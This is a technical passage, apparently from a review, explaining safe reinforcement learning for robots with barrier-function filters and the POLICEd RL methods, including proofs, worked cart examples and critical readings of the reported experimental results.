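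*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* identifies two open problems for filters of this kind, infeasibility and deadlock. In deadlock, the policy commands forward motion, but the filter cancels the command and the robot stands still.

### Filters in reinforcement learning

The simplest way to combine a filter with reinforcement learning is to train the policy as usual and add the filter afterwards. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, because the filter corrects any unsafe action the policy outputs. Performance usually suffers, however, because the policy was trained without those corrections. The alternative is to run the filter during training as well, but the designer must then decide how the policy should learn from the corrections.

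Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, filter each proposed action in the simulator and also change the reward. One added term penalises proposals that violate the barrier inequality, and another penalises the distance between the proposal and the filtered action. They compared the ingredients on a navigation task, in which a point moves through a plane with obstacles, over 1,000 random layouts:

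| Training | Success with the filter running | Success with the filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

In the second row, a policy trained with a filter did worse without it than a policy trained with no safety measures at all, presumably because the filter had caught every mistake and the policy had none to learn from. Success means reaching the goal, so the 1 per cent of runs that failed in the first row may include some that only ran out of time.

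Yang and colleagues then removed the filter and ran their policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. It avoided obstacles even when the operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. This is a good engineering result, but the policy does not enforce a hard constraint. In their simulations, removing the filter lowered performance by about six percentage points.

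The method also does not handle high relative degree. Its barriers are first-order because Yang and colleagues model the robot as a point whose velocity is the input. The real inputs are set-points for twelve joints, which affect the robot's velocity only through motors, limbs and contacts with the ground. The advantage of the simple model is that the designer needs to supply only the gradient of h and some kinematics, such as how the joint velocities move the foot, and no masses or forces. For this velocity-controlled model, Yang and colleagues also prove that a continuous-time filter gives a weaker guarantee in a simulator that advances in steps. The guaranteed lower bound on h falls below zero by an amount that vanishes only as the step length does.

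Yun and colleagues keep the filter in place permanently and control a harder plant, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It must fly a vertical loop, including a full flip, beneath a ceiling at 3 metres. The reference loop rises to 3.5 metres, so a policy that tracks it accurately will break the constraint. The inputs are the thrust a and the body's rotation rates.

This plant exposes a weakness of HOCBFs when inputs differ in relative degree. With h = 3 − p_z, where p_z is the altitude, the second derivative is

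ḧ = 9.81 − a cos θ

where θ is the tilt from upright. The thrust appears here, so the chain stops at r = 2. The turning rates change θ, and their effect on h shows up only in a later derivative. An HOCBF filter can therefore adjust only the thrust. When the quadrotor is tilted by 90 degrees, the thrust has no vertical effect either, and the filter can do nothing at the moment when a pilot would rotate the vehicle.

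Their own filter, PS2-RL, avoids the chain by using a *backup policy* that can bring the quadrotor to a hover below the ceiling. At every control step, the filter simulates the backup policy for two seconds from the current state and computes how the current input would shift the simulated path. It then makes the smallest change to the proposed input that keeps the whole path under the ceiling and ends it in a small region around hover, where a standard linear controller is provably safe. Every input affects the future path, so the constraints depend on the turning rates as well as the thrust. The program is feasible from any state that the backup policy can recover from, because the backup policy's own input satisfies the constraints. Breeden and Panagou's fixed evasive manoeuvre uses the same idea, but PS2-RL trains a neural network to perform the manoeuvre by reinforcement learning. The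 learned manoeuvre recovers from 84 per cent of the relevant starting states, compared with 60 per cent for a hand-designed one.

Yun and colleagues then trained the task policy through the filter. Because the quadratic program is differentiable, the learning algorithm can propagate performance errors back through the correction to the network's weights. Over ten training runs with 1,000 test flights each, no flight crossed the ceiling, and the typical position error was 0.59 metres. An HOCBF filter combined with the CBF-RL training scheme was also safe in every flight, but its position error was 3.71 metres. Yun and colleagues clipped that filter's output to respect the actuator limits, which removes its formal guarantee, so only the experiments support its safety.

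They also tested the filter's effects in training and in flight separately, using the policy with the best tracking. Without the filter, this policy crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 flights, because it had learned to fly well with the filter's corrections but had not learned the constraint itself. When they instead added the filter to a policy trained without it, all flights were safe, but the policy trained through the filter had position, velocity and attitude errors that were 41 to 45 per cent lower.

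Yun and colleagues state that this requires a deterministic model of the plant in equations or a simulator that returns derivatives. The guarantee covers only flights that start where the backup policy can recover, and they discarded other starting states. The theorem assumes that the filter checks the simulated path at every time, but in the experiments it checked the path only at a finite set of times.

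### Which terms need the equations

For r = 2 and linear gains, the inequality that an HOCBF filter enforces is

L_f²h + (L_gL_f h)u + (k₁ + k₂)L_f h + k₁k₂h ≥ 0

The symbol L_f h, called a *Lie derivative*, stands for ∇h·f, the rate of change of h due to the drift. Applying the operation again gives L_f²h = ∇(L_f h)·f and L_gL_f h = ∇(L_f h)·g. With h = y_max − y, the four quantities are these:

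| Term | What it is | For the cart | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | distance to the limit | 1 − y | the constraint only |
| L_f h | −ẏ | −v | f, unless sensors measure ẏ |
| L_f²h | −ÿ at zero input | 0 | f and its derivatives in the state |
| L_gL_f h | change in −ÿ per unit of input | −1 | g, and the derivatives of f |

For higher r, each extra stage adds one Lie derivative to the list, and the last two entries require derivatives of f up to order r − 1.

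Errors in these terms lead to constraint violations. Pan and colleagues' quadrotor, using a plain HOCBF filter, never entered the forbidden region around its obstacle in still air. A fan blowing at 18 km/h added an acceleration missing from L_f²h. The quadrotor then spent 31 per cent of the time inside the forbidden region on the parts of the circuit where the wind mattered most.

For a black box, the formulas in the last two rows are unavailable, but the first two rows remain available if the sensors measure the generalized inertia. If the plant is known to be control-affine, with a single input and with ẏ among its state variables, two queries at the current state, one at zero input and one at unit input, would give the numerical values of L_f²h and L_gL_f h there. But the filter would need new queries at every control step. Also, no finite number of queries can prove by itself that a permitted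 input satisfies the inequality at every state in the set, which is the part of the definition that failed for the cart at y = −19. Some methods replace f and g with a learned model, as in *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics* (2019). Yun and colleagues hold that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. That knowledge need not be a formula; Bouvier and colleagues, for example, use a bound on how far the dynamics depart from an affine function in one small region.

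## Networks made affine in one region, and the buffer for relative degree one

A bound on how far the plant departs from an affine function is useful only if the policy is affine in the same region. The closed loop is then nearly affine there, so a few queries at the region's corners are enough to bound its behavior inside. Ordinary training does not produce a policy that is affine in a chosen region. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier and colleagues use an algorithm called POLICE to make the policy affine in a region next to the constraint limit, and they derive a guarantee for constraints of relative degree one.

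### Why the corners are enough

A *polytope* is a bounded region with flat faces and no dents, such as a triangle or a box, and its corners are its *vertices*. Every point s of a polytope with vertices v₁, …, v_N is a weighted average of them:

s = α₁v₁ + … + α_N v_N, with α_k ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + α_N = 1

An affine function g preserves such averages, so

g(s) = α₁g(v₁) + … + α_N g(v_N)

An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. So if g is at most −1 at every vertex, it is at most −1 everywhere in the polytope.

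Other functions offer no such assurance. Bouvier and colleagues illustrate their method with a point that moves in the unit square, where the input a sets its velocity directly. A wall runs along s₂ = 0.7 from s₁ = 0.4 to s₁ = 1, and the target lies beyond it at (0.9, 0.9). The rectangle just below the wall has s₁ between 0.4 and 1 and s₂ between 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose the policy's upward command is

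a₂ = −0.1 + max(s₁ − 0.4, 0) − 2 max(s₁ − 0.7, 0)

At all four vertices of the rectangle the command is −0.1, so the point retreats from the wall. Halfway along, at s₁ = 0.7, the command is +0.2 and the point passes through it. To catch this, a designer who doesn't know the policy's shape would have to test many points inside the rectangle, spaced according to how sharply the policy can vary.

### Activation patterns

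The formula for a₂ is a small neural network. Each term max(z, 0) is a *ReLU* neuron. Its *pre-activation* z is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the *bias*. The neuron is on and outputs z when z is positive, and it is off and outputs zero when z is negative. Larger networks feed the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next.

A network's *activation pattern* is the list of its neurons that are on. While the pattern stays fixed, each neuron either always copies its pre-activation or always outputs zero, so the network is a composition of affine maps and is itself affine. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise affine, with different slopes on different polytopes of its input space. The example policy has kinks at s₁ = 0.4 and s₁ = 0.7, and the second kink runs through the rectangle.

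To make a network affine on a chosen polytope, Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *POLICE*, require each neuron's pre-activation to have the same sign at all the vertices. Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025), in *mPOLICE*, prove layer by layer that this condition is sufficient. A first-layer pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so if it has the same sign at every vertex, it has that sign throughout the polytope. The first layer's output is then affine there, which makes the second layer's pre-activations affine too, and the same argument applies to them.

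The condition is strictly only sufficient, although Balestriero and LeCun also call it necessary. For example, max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0) equals z everywhere, even though both neurons switch at z = 0. The safety guarantee relies only on sufficiency.

### One extra bias per layer

POLICE imposes the condition by correcting the biases, one layer at a time:

1. Compute every neuron's pre-activation at every vertex.
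2. If it is positive at half of the vertices or more, the neuron should be on throughout the polytope, and otherwise off.
3. Shift the neuron's bias by the smallest amount that leaves no vertex on the wrong side of zero.
4. Pass the training data and the vertices through the corrected layer, and repeat for the next one.

In the example, the pre-activation s₁ − 0.4 is 0 at two vertices and 0.6 at the other two, so that neuron needs no correction. The second neuron's pre-activation, s₁ − 0.7, is −0.3 at two vertices and 0.3 at the other two. A tie counts as on, so POLICE adds 0.3 to the bias and the neuron becomes max(s₁ − 0.4, 0). On the rectangle the policy is now

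a₂ = −0.1 + (s₁ − 0.4) − 2(s₁ − 0.4) = 0.3 − s₁

which runs from −0.1 at one end to −0.7 at the other. The gap in the middle has gone.

A bias acts on the whole input space, so the correction also changes the policy outside the polytope. At (0.7, 0.2), far below the wall, the command drops from 0.2 to −0.4. Training must compensate for such side effects, and it can do so because the algorithm recomputes the correction at every pass and lets gradients flow through it. The network therefore stays affine on the polytope throughout training, and an ordinary optimiser still works. Afterwards, the designer permanently adds the final corrections to the biases, so the finished network needs no extra computation to run. Balestriero and LeCun reject the simpler option of using a separate affine formula inside the polytope and a free network outside, because the output would jump at the boundary.

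In the reported timings, training passes took 1.4 to 6.6 times as long with the correction as without it. The added time grows in proportion to the number of vertices, which depends heavily on the polytope. The timings used a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, which has only D + 1 vertices in D dimensions. Buffers in control tend to be boxes, which have 2^D vertices, or 1,024 for ten state variables and over a million for twenty.

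POLICE makes the policy affine on the rectangle, but training determines its slope and offset. For example, the rules a₂ = 0.3 − s₁ and a₂ = s₁ − 0.3 are both affine there, but the second drives the point into the wall.

### Several regions

A pole that must not fall to either side needs a buffer on each side. Giving POLICE the vertices of both buffers at once makes the network affine on their convex hull, which includes everything between them. Applying POLICE to one buffer and then the other preserves only the second correction.

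Ataei and colleagues use a single neuron to show why changing the biases alone can't solve this. Let z = wx + b with w > 0, and suppose the neuron should be on for x between 0 and 1 and off for x between 2 and 3. The first requirement gives b ≥ 0 and the second gives b ≤ −3w, so no b satisfies both. If the weight can change as well, w = −1 and b = 1.5 meet both requirements.

Ataei and colleagues' algorithm, mPOLICE, therefore adjusts weights and biases together. It first assigns each region an activation pattern. Choosing the best patterns is NP-hard, so it uses heuristics, picking each pattern by majority vote or from the average pre-activation. If two regions get the same pattern, it flips a few neurons in one of them, usually those closest to zero. A small quadratic program in each layer then finds the smallest parameter change that puts every region on its assigned side of each neuron's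 boundary.

In their classification and regression examples, this added roughly 5 to 25 per cent to training time, though the computation needed for each correction rises quickly with the network's depth and width. Accuracy also falls. When they fitted a network to sin x with requirements on two intervals, the mean squared error outside those intervals rose from about 0.0044 to 0.0072.

In the same example, the network is exactly affine on each interval, but mPOLICE trains the required output values with a penalty, up to a tolerance. The measured violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008 without reaching zero. A designer who wanted a hard limit would have to train against a slightly stricter one and check the vertices at the end. mPOLICE also corrects the network only periodically, every 50 passes through the data in one experiment, so the network needs a final correction when training stops. Ataei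 and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### A buffer that repels

*POLICEd RL* uses a single region. It writes s for the measured state and d for the limit, so the constraint is Cs ≤ d. The buffer is the layer of states just below the limit,

d − w ≤ Cs ≤ d

where w is its width. Since Bouvier and colleagues assume that the state space is itself a polytope, the buffer is one too, and POLICE makes the policy affine on it. At every vertex v they then require

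Cf(v, π(v)) ≤ −2ε

that is, Cṡ ≤ −2ε. The constrained quantity must be falling at a rate of at least 2ε. The number ε is an *approximation measure*, a bound on how far the plant is from affine inside the buffer. Some matrices A, B and c must exist for which

|Cf(s, u) − C(As + Bu + c)| ≤ ε

at every state s in the buffer and for every permitted input u. Checking the guarantee takes a valid ε, which the designer has to estimate from samples, but not the matrices themselves.

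The proof has four steps:

1. At a vertex the true rate is at most −2ε. The affine approximation differs from it by at most ε, so the approximate rate there is at most −ε.
2. With an affine policy in place of u, the approximate rate is an affine function of the state alone. By the vertex argument it is at most −ε throughout the buffer.
3. The true rate exceeds the approximate one by at most ε, so Cṡ ≤ 0 everywhere in the buffer.
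4. A trajectory that starts below the limit and reaches it must travel through the buffer, or through the rest of it if it starts inside. Cs increases on the way, so by the mean value theorem Cṡ is positive at some moment inside the buffer, which contradicts step 3.

The margin is twice the error ε because the plant may lie ε below its approximation at the vertices and ε above it inside the region. In that worst case, a measured rate of −2ε at the vertices gives a rate of zero inside the region, so a smaller margin would not be enough.

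The resulting policy is more cautious than a control barrier function requires, because Cs may not increase anywhere in the buffer, even slowly. In continuous time, a trajectory that starts outside the buffer can reach its outer face but not cross it, so the effective limit is d − w. But the designer checks a finite list of inequalities only once, before deployment, and the plant then runs without a filter. The theorem covers only trajectories that stay inside the state space in which the buffer was defined.

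### Whether a suitable policy exists

Training can't succeed if no affine policy meets the condition. Bouvier and colleagues turn this into a calculation. On the buffer the policy has the form u = Ds + e, so the task is to find a matrix D and a vector e such that, at every vertex v,

C((A + BD)v + Be + c) ≤ −ε

and Dv + e is a permitted input.

When the permitted inputs form a polytope, both conditions are linear in the unknown entries of D and e, so a linear program can find a solution or show that none exists. This step needs numerical values for A, B and c, for example from a least-squares fit.

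For example, suppose a cart's command sets its velocity relative to a conveyor belt that carries it toward the wall, so that ẏ = 0.3 + u. The plant is affine and ε = 0. If |u| ≤ 1, the constant command u = −0.3 solves the program. If |u| ≤ 0.2, the program has no solution, because ẏ is at least 0.1 for every allowed command. Relative degree one ensures that the first condition has a solution, since a large enough input can overcome any drift, but the second condition depends on the actuators.

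Bouvier and colleagues describe the program as equivalent to finding a policy that satisfies their theorem, which is slightly too strong. Any solution is safe if A, B and c fit the plant within ε, because the proof can start from step 2. But an approximate rate of −ε at a vertex allows a true rate between −2ε and 0, so a safe solution may still fail the theorem's test at the vertices. Replacing −ε with −3ε in the program would prevent this but make the problem harder to solve.

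Actuator limits also complicate the network's design. Engineers usually keep a policy's output in range with a final tanh or sigmoid layer, but the curvature of these functions would stop the policy from being affine in the buffer. Clipping the output would keep the policy piecewise affine but could add a kink inside the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues instead penalise out-of-range outputs during training and report that this worked in all their experiments. If the set of permitted outputs is convex, the designer can then confirm that the policy stays in range throughout the buffer by checking its output at each vertex.

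### Time steps

If the simulator returns the next state after a step of length δt, the condition at the vertices becomes

C(s_next − s) ≤ −2ε δt

Preventing steps inside the buffer from increasing Cs isn't enough, since a fast plant could start a step outside the buffer and finish it beyond the limit. Bouvier and colleagues therefore also require that one step under the policy from any safe state increase Cs by at most w, so a step that starts outside the buffer can't reach the limit.

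For the point in the unit square, δt = 0.1 and commands lie between −1 and 1, so a step raises s₂ by at most 0.1. The buffer is therefore 0.1 wide. When the largest step is not obvious, the method samples random states and actions and uses the largest step observed.

The wall in this example is shorter than the half-space that the theorem assumes, so a step can cross it near its open end. From (0.38, 0.65), just left of the buffer, the command (1, 1) takes the point to (0.48, 0.75), and the straight path crosses the wall at s₁ = 0.43. Neither condition prevents this step, because it obeys the width rule and starts outside the buffer. Extending the buffer sideways by the length of one step would prevent such crossings.

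### The training loop

The guarantee depends on the final check at the vertices, and training only has to produce a policy that passes it. Bouvier and colleagues alternate between two training phases. The first is ordinary reinforcement learning, with typically one run in ten starting inside the buffer, and it lasts until the reward reaches a threshold. In the second, they place the plant at the vertices, let the policy act for one step and test the repulsion condition. They add any failures to the training data with a negative reward.

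Pursuing reward often weakens the repulsion, and restoring the repulsion often lowers the reward, so the two phases repeat until the policy passes both tests, though the loop is not guaranteed to end. The printed pseudocode would end the loop once either test passes, but the accompanying text requires both. Bouvier and colleagues also found it helpful to start with a buffer of size zero and enlarge it as the policy improved.

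They tested the loop on the simulated pole on a cart, with a constraint of relative degree one. While the pole leans between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, its angular velocity must not become positive. The estimated ε was 0.7, so the angular acceleration at the vertices had to be −1.4 or lower, and the buffer was 1.03 wide in angular velocity. The POLICEd policy reached the maximum reward and met the condition over the whole buffer by episode 1,180. An ordinary network trained with the same procedure and penalties also reached the maximum reward, but in five runs it never met the condition over the whole buffer, and its reward dropped sharply during the constraint phase.

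### The robot arm

The larger test uses a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm. Its hand must reach a fixed target while avoiding a box-shaped region just above the target. The policy commands changes in the joint angles directly, so the hand's position has relative degree one. Bouvier and colleagues ran each finished policy for 500 episodes from random starting positions.

The POLICEd policy and one of the baselines use TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The second baseline is Achiam and colleagues' Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which caps the expected cost. The third, PPO-Barrier, trains a neural network as a barrier function.

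| Policy | No violation | Reached the target | Reached it without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd | 100% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| PPO-Barrier | 86.2% | 100% | 86.2% |
| CPO | 89.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TD3 | 28.4% | 75.8% | 12.0% |
| POLICEd, no violation penalty in training | 41.6% | 48.0% | 41.6% |
| TD3, no violation penalty in training | 53.4% | 99.8% | 48.8% |

CPO's high safety score means little because its arm rarely reached the target. CPO often failed to converge even after 20,000 episodes. PPO-Barrier is a stronger comparison because it always reached the target, but it entered the forbidden region in about one episode in seven.

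The policy in the fifth row was also exactly affine in the buffer, yet it avoided violations in only 41.6 per cent of episodes. The target was just below the forbidden region and there was no penalty for entering it, so nothing in training pushed the affine function to point away from the region. The architecture therefore does not provide a guarantee by itself, but it makes one easy to check.

Bouvier and colleagues write that their policy has the highest rate of completion without violation "by a 40% margin", but their table doesn't support that margin. The gap to PPO-Barrier is 7.2 percentage points, or about 8 per cent in relative terms. The gap closest to 40 points is the 44.6-point gap to TD3 trained without the penalty. Bouvier (2024) repeats the 40% figure beside the same table in a blog post, *An Overview of "POLICEd RL"*.

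The results may also depend a good deal on the training run. The paper's table has another row for TD3 trained without the penalty, where the evaluation also omits the penalty. That policy avoided violations in 69.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 53.4 per cent in the last row above. Removing a term from the score shouldn't change where the arm goes, so either these are separate training runs or some other setting changed. The difference of almost 16 percentage points is larger than the gap in safety between the POLICEd policy and PPO-Barrier.

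The 100 per cent is also an experimental result, and the theorem only partly explains it. The theorem covers a single flat limit, whereas the forbidden region is a box that the hand can approach from any side. Bouvier and colleagues say the buffer surrounds this box, but by their dimensions it extends 0.04 above the box, 0.01 on each side and not at all below, where the target is.

The condition also can't be tested at most vertices of the ten-dimensional box. The state consists of seven joint angles and the three hand coordinates they determine, so most vertices combine angles with a hand position that those angles don't produce, and a simulator can't be placed in such a state. Bouvier and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. Without a proof for this geometry, 500 episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about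 0.6 per cent. Even that rate would be far better than any baseline's.

### Why relative degree two defeats the condition

The repulsion condition limits Cṡ, which doesn't contain the input when r is 2 or more. In the linear program, CB is zero, D and e drop out of the first condition, and it reduces to

C(Av + c) ≤ −ε

No policy can influence this inequality. It holds only if the plant is already moving away from the limit at every vertex.

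The rescaled cart with ÿ = u and the limit y ≤ 1 shows the problem. If the buffer covers y between 0.9 and 1 and speeds v between −1 and 1, the condition fails at the two vertices with v = 1, because ẏ is 1 there whatever the policy does. If the designer cuts the buffer down to speeds of zero or less, every vertex passes, because ẏ = v ≤ 0 and ε = 0. But a cart that arrives at y = 0.9 with v = 0.4 can then reach the limit without entering the buffer.

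This failure can go unnoticed in a simulator with time steps, because the sampled cart appears to have relative degree one, so the first condition of the linear program has a solution. For a cart moving toward the wall at v = 1 m/s with steps of Δ = 0.02 seconds, that solution requires a deceleration of at least 2v/Δ = 100 m/s², but the cart's brakes can provide only 2 m/s².

The pole experiment avoids the difficulty by constraining the angular velocity instead of the angle. The resulting guarantee covers a pole that is already swinging back toward vertical, but not one at 0.15 radians that is still falling outward. Bouvier and colleagues also tested how well the policy kept the angle itself within 0.2 radians. The policy succeeded from more starting states than the ordinary network, but they note that their theory gives no guarantee for this constraint. Their later paper extends the method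 to constraints of this kind.

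## The buffer for constraints of relative degree two or more

The repulsion condition of *POLICEd RL* forbids the state from approaching the limit inside the buffer, but a policy cannot enforce this at relative degree two. Bouvier and colleagues therefore relax the condition in their later method, High Relative Degree POLICEd RL. The state may approach the limit inside the buffer, but the permitted speed of approach falls to zero at the limit. As before, POLICE makes the policy affine on the buffer, and the designer checks inequalities at the buffer's vertices.

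### Building the buffer

The designer chooses an outer edge y_min below the limit y_max, and the highest approach speed ẏ_max that the buffer should accept at that edge. Between the edge and the limit, the permitted speed falls along a straight line:

ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y), with β = ẏ_max/(y_max − y_min)

For a buffer 2 metres wide and an entry speed of 2 m/s, β is 1 per second.

If this speed bound always held, y could never reach y_max. It is the first-order barrier condition with gain β, and at relative degree two or more it doesn't contain the input. Bouvier and colleagues differentiate both sides to get a braking inequality:

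ÿ ≤ −βẏ

If the speed bound holds when the state enters the buffer and the braking inequality holds from then on, the speed bound continues to hold. The method needs only this implication. The speed bound doesn't imply the braking inequality, because one quantity can stay below another without changing more slowly.

When r = 2, the input appears in ÿ, so the policy can enforce the braking inequality directly. When r = 3, ÿ belongs to the generalized inertia. The braking inequality then becomes one more bound on the buffer, and the policy has to enforce y⁽³⁾ ≤ −βÿ. In the coordinates s₁ = y, s₂ = ẏ, …, s_r = y^(r−1), the upper bounds for general r are

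s₁ ≤ y_max
s₂ ≤ β(y_max − s₁)
s₃ ≤ −βs₂
…
s_r ≤ −βs_(r−1)

Bouvier and colleagues say that backstepping inspired this construction. Backstepping is a control technique that treats each derivative as a command for the one below it and works back to the real input.

Each of these r coordinates also needs a constant lower bound, starting with y_min for s₁. A polytope P bounds the remaining n − r state variables, such as the cart's position and velocity in the pendulum experiment. Since every bound is linear, the buffer is a polytope. The policy does not have to enforce the lower bounds or P, so the designer should make them wide enough to contain the trajectories that need protection.

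The lower bounds must also stay below the upper bounds throughout the buffer, or a trajectory could be forced out of the buffer where they cross. Bouvier and colleagues derive the conditions s₂^min ≤ 0, s₃^min ≤ −βẏ_max, s₄^min ≤ β²s₂^min, and so on for the remaining bounds.

### The dissipation condition and the theorem

At every vertex v of the buffer, the closed loop must satisfy the *dissipation condition*

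y^(r) ≤ −2ε − βv_r

where v_r is the value of y^(r−1) at that vertex. The name refers to the generalized inertia, which the policy has to dissipate before y reaches the limit. To test a vertex, the designer converts it back to a measured state with the inverse of T, computes the policy's input there, and queries f. The derivative of T then turns the answer into a rate of change of s_r, which is y^(r).

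In *POLICEd RL*, the approximation measure ε bounded the plant's departure from an affine function for every permitted input. The later paper requires this bound only for the inputs that the policy gives in the buffer. This can make ε much smaller, but the designer has to re-estimate it whenever training changes the policy.

The theorem applies to a deterministic plant with a known invertible map T and a policy that is affine on the buffer. It has four further hypotheses:

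1. ε is a valid approximation measure over the whole buffer.
2. The dissipation condition holds at every vertex.
3. At some time t₀ the state is strictly below each of the r upper bounds.
4. From t₀ until some later time t₁, the first r coordinates stay at or above their lower bounds and the other coordinates stay in P.

The theorem guarantees that the state stays strictly below all the upper bounds from t₀ until t₁, so y stays below y_max. It rules out only an exit through the upper bounds. The trajectory may still leave the buffer through any other face, and the theorem no longer applies once it does.

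### The proof

The proof begins by extending the dissipation condition from the vertices to the whole buffer. This works as it did for relative degree one, because the new term −βv_r is affine and averages over the vertices like the rest. The result is that

y^(r) ≤ −βy^(r−1)

everywhere in the buffer.

What remains is to get from the r-th derivative down to y. For r = 2, consider the sum ẏ + βy. Its rate of change is ÿ + βẏ, which is never positive in the buffer, so the sum cannot rise. It was below βy_max at t₀, and it stays there. Rearranged, this is the speed bound, and integrating the speed bound gives

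y_max − y(t) ≥ (y_max − y(t₀)) e^(−β(t − t₀))

The gap to the limit can shrink exponentially, but it cannot close.

For higher r, the same step is repeated. The sum y^(r−1) + βy^(r−2) cannot rise, because its rate of change, y^(r) + βy^(r−1), is never positive. The sum was negative at t₀, so it stays negative and y^(r−1) < −βy^(r−2), which is the same inequality one order lower. After r − 1 steps the argument reaches ẏ + βy and ends as it did for r = 2.

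The published proof has a gap that is easy to close. It applies the inequality y^(r) ≤ −βy^(r−1) over the whole interval from t₀ to t₁, but the inequality holds only inside the buffer, and the proof has not yet shown that the trajectory stays below the upper bounds for that long. To close the gap, suppose that the trajectory reaches an upper bound, and consider the first time it does. Until then it has been in the buffer, so none of the sums has risen. Each sum began strictly below its limit, so it must still be strictly below it, which contradicts the assumption. This is why the third hypothesis needs strict inequalities.

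### A cart in a triangle

The rescaled cart, with ÿ = u and |u| ≤ 1, is the simplest example. Let the buffer run from y = 0 to the limit at y = 1, with ẏ_max = 1, so that β = 1. With a lower speed bound of zero, the buffer is a triangle in the plane of y and ẏ with vertices (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its sloping edge is the line ẏ = 1 − y.

The plant is affine, so ε = 0 and the dissipation condition is u ≤ −ẏ. It requires u ≤ 0 at (0, 0) and at (1, 0), and u ≤ −1 at (0, 1). The policy u = −ẏ meets all three with equality. Under this policy ẏ + y never changes, so the cart moves through the triangle along straight lines parallel to the sloping edge. A cart that enters at (0, 0.9) follows

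y(t) = 0.9(1 − e^(−t))

and tends to 0.9 without reaching it.

The constant command u = −1 also passes at all three vertices. It stops the same cart at y = 0.405 and then drives it back. The policy u = −0.5ẏ fails only at the vertex (0, 1), where it gives −0.5 instead of −1. Under this policy, the cart that enters at speed 0.9 hits the wall after 1.62 time units at speed 0.4.

The condition thus leaves training some freedom in how hard to brake, but every policy that satisfies it keeps slow carts away from the wall. Since ẏ + y cannot rise in the buffer, a cart that enters at y = 0 with speed 0.3 can get no farther than y = 0.3. To get closer to the wall, it would have to back out of the buffer and enter faster. A task that rewards the cart for stopping close to the wall therefore conflicts with this buffer, even though slow carts are the easiest to stop. A narrower buffer reduces the conflict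 but lowers the maximum speed at which the cart can enter.

### What the straight edge costs

At y = 0.5 and ẏ = 0.9, the cart needs a distance of 0.405 to stop under full braking, so it can stop at y = 0.905. But the triangle includes only speeds up to 0.5 at that position, and the theorem gives no guarantee for this state. The triangle contains about 53 per cent, by area, of the states between y = 0 and y = 1 from which a cart moving toward the wall can still stop.

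The loss comes from when the braking happens. Breeden and Panagou dissipate inertia at a constant rate a_max, which for r = 2 gives the parabola of the stopping-distance rule. Under the dissipation condition, the required deceleration is proportional to speed, so it is greatest at the outer edge and fades as the cart slows down. The hardest-braking vertex, (y_min, ẏ_max), requires a deceleration of

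ẏ_max²/(y_max − y_min) + 2ε

With ε = 0 and a maximum deceleration a, the buffer must be at least ẏ_max²/a wide, which is twice the stopping distance. The original cart, which can brake at 2 m/s², needs a 2-metre buffer for an entry speed of 2 m/s, although it can stop in 1 metre.

A different triangle would not permit the state (0.5, 0.9) either. Of all the buffers that the rescaled cart's brakes allow, the one that permits the highest speed at y = 0.5 has its outer edge there, and its entry speed is √0.5, or about 0.71.

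The affine form of the policy doesn't cause this, because the constant command u = −1 is affine and stops the cart in time from every state under the parabola. A polygon with more corners could follow the parabola more closely, but each sloping edge would have its own β, so the designer would need a separate inequality for each edge.

Weak actuators can make the condition impossible to meet. If the rescaled cart could brake at only 0.8, no policy would satisfy the condition at (0, 1), and the designer would have to reduce ẏ_max to about 0.89 or widen the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted inputs may rule out a suitable policy. They use reinforcement learning to search for one and the theorem to check the result.

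A failed search wouldn't show that no such policy exists. The linear program from *POLICEd RL* could help settle whether one does if the designer has a fitted affine model of y^(r) that is accurate to within ε for all permitted inputs. Adding −βv_r to the right-hand side of the program adapts it to the new condition. The constraint on y^(r) contains the input, unlike the constraint on ẏ, so the policy's coefficients no longer drop out.

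### The barrier function behind the buffer

The buffer's upper bounds look like the conditions in a chain for a high-order control barrier function (HOCBF), and with the right gains they are the same. Take h = y_max − y and use linear functions in the chain, with first gain β and every later gain zero:

ψ₀ = y_max − y
ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + βψ₀ = −ẏ + β(y_max − y)
ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ = −ÿ − βẏ
…
ψ_r = ψ̇_(r−1) = −y^(r) − βy^(r−1)

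The upper bounds are equivalent to ψ₀, …, ψ_(r−1) being nonnegative. With ε = 0, the dissipation condition is ψ_r ≥ 0, the inequality that an HOCBF filter enforces. With a positive ε, it is ψ_r ≥ 2ε at the vertices, which gives ψ_r ≥ 0 between them. Bouvier and colleagues describe their method as a departure from CBF methods, which is true of its use of a black box, but its invariance argument is a limiting case of the older CBF argument.

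It is only a limiting case because the standard definitions exclude zero gains. Xiao and Belta require each function in the chain to be strictly increasing, which rules out the zero function. The pole-placement formulation of Ames and colleagues requires real, negative poles, but this chain has one pole at −β and r − 1 poles at zero. Invariance still holds because a quantity that starts positive and cannot decrease stays positive.

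Zero gains do make the policy more cautious. For r = 2, the set of protected states is the same as for an HOCBF with first gain β, apart from the buffer's lower bounds, but the two conditions permit different accelerations inside it. For the rescaled cart, the highest permitted accelerations are these:

| Position and speed | HOCBF with both gains 1 | Dissipation condition |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3) | 0.4 | −0.3 |
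| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

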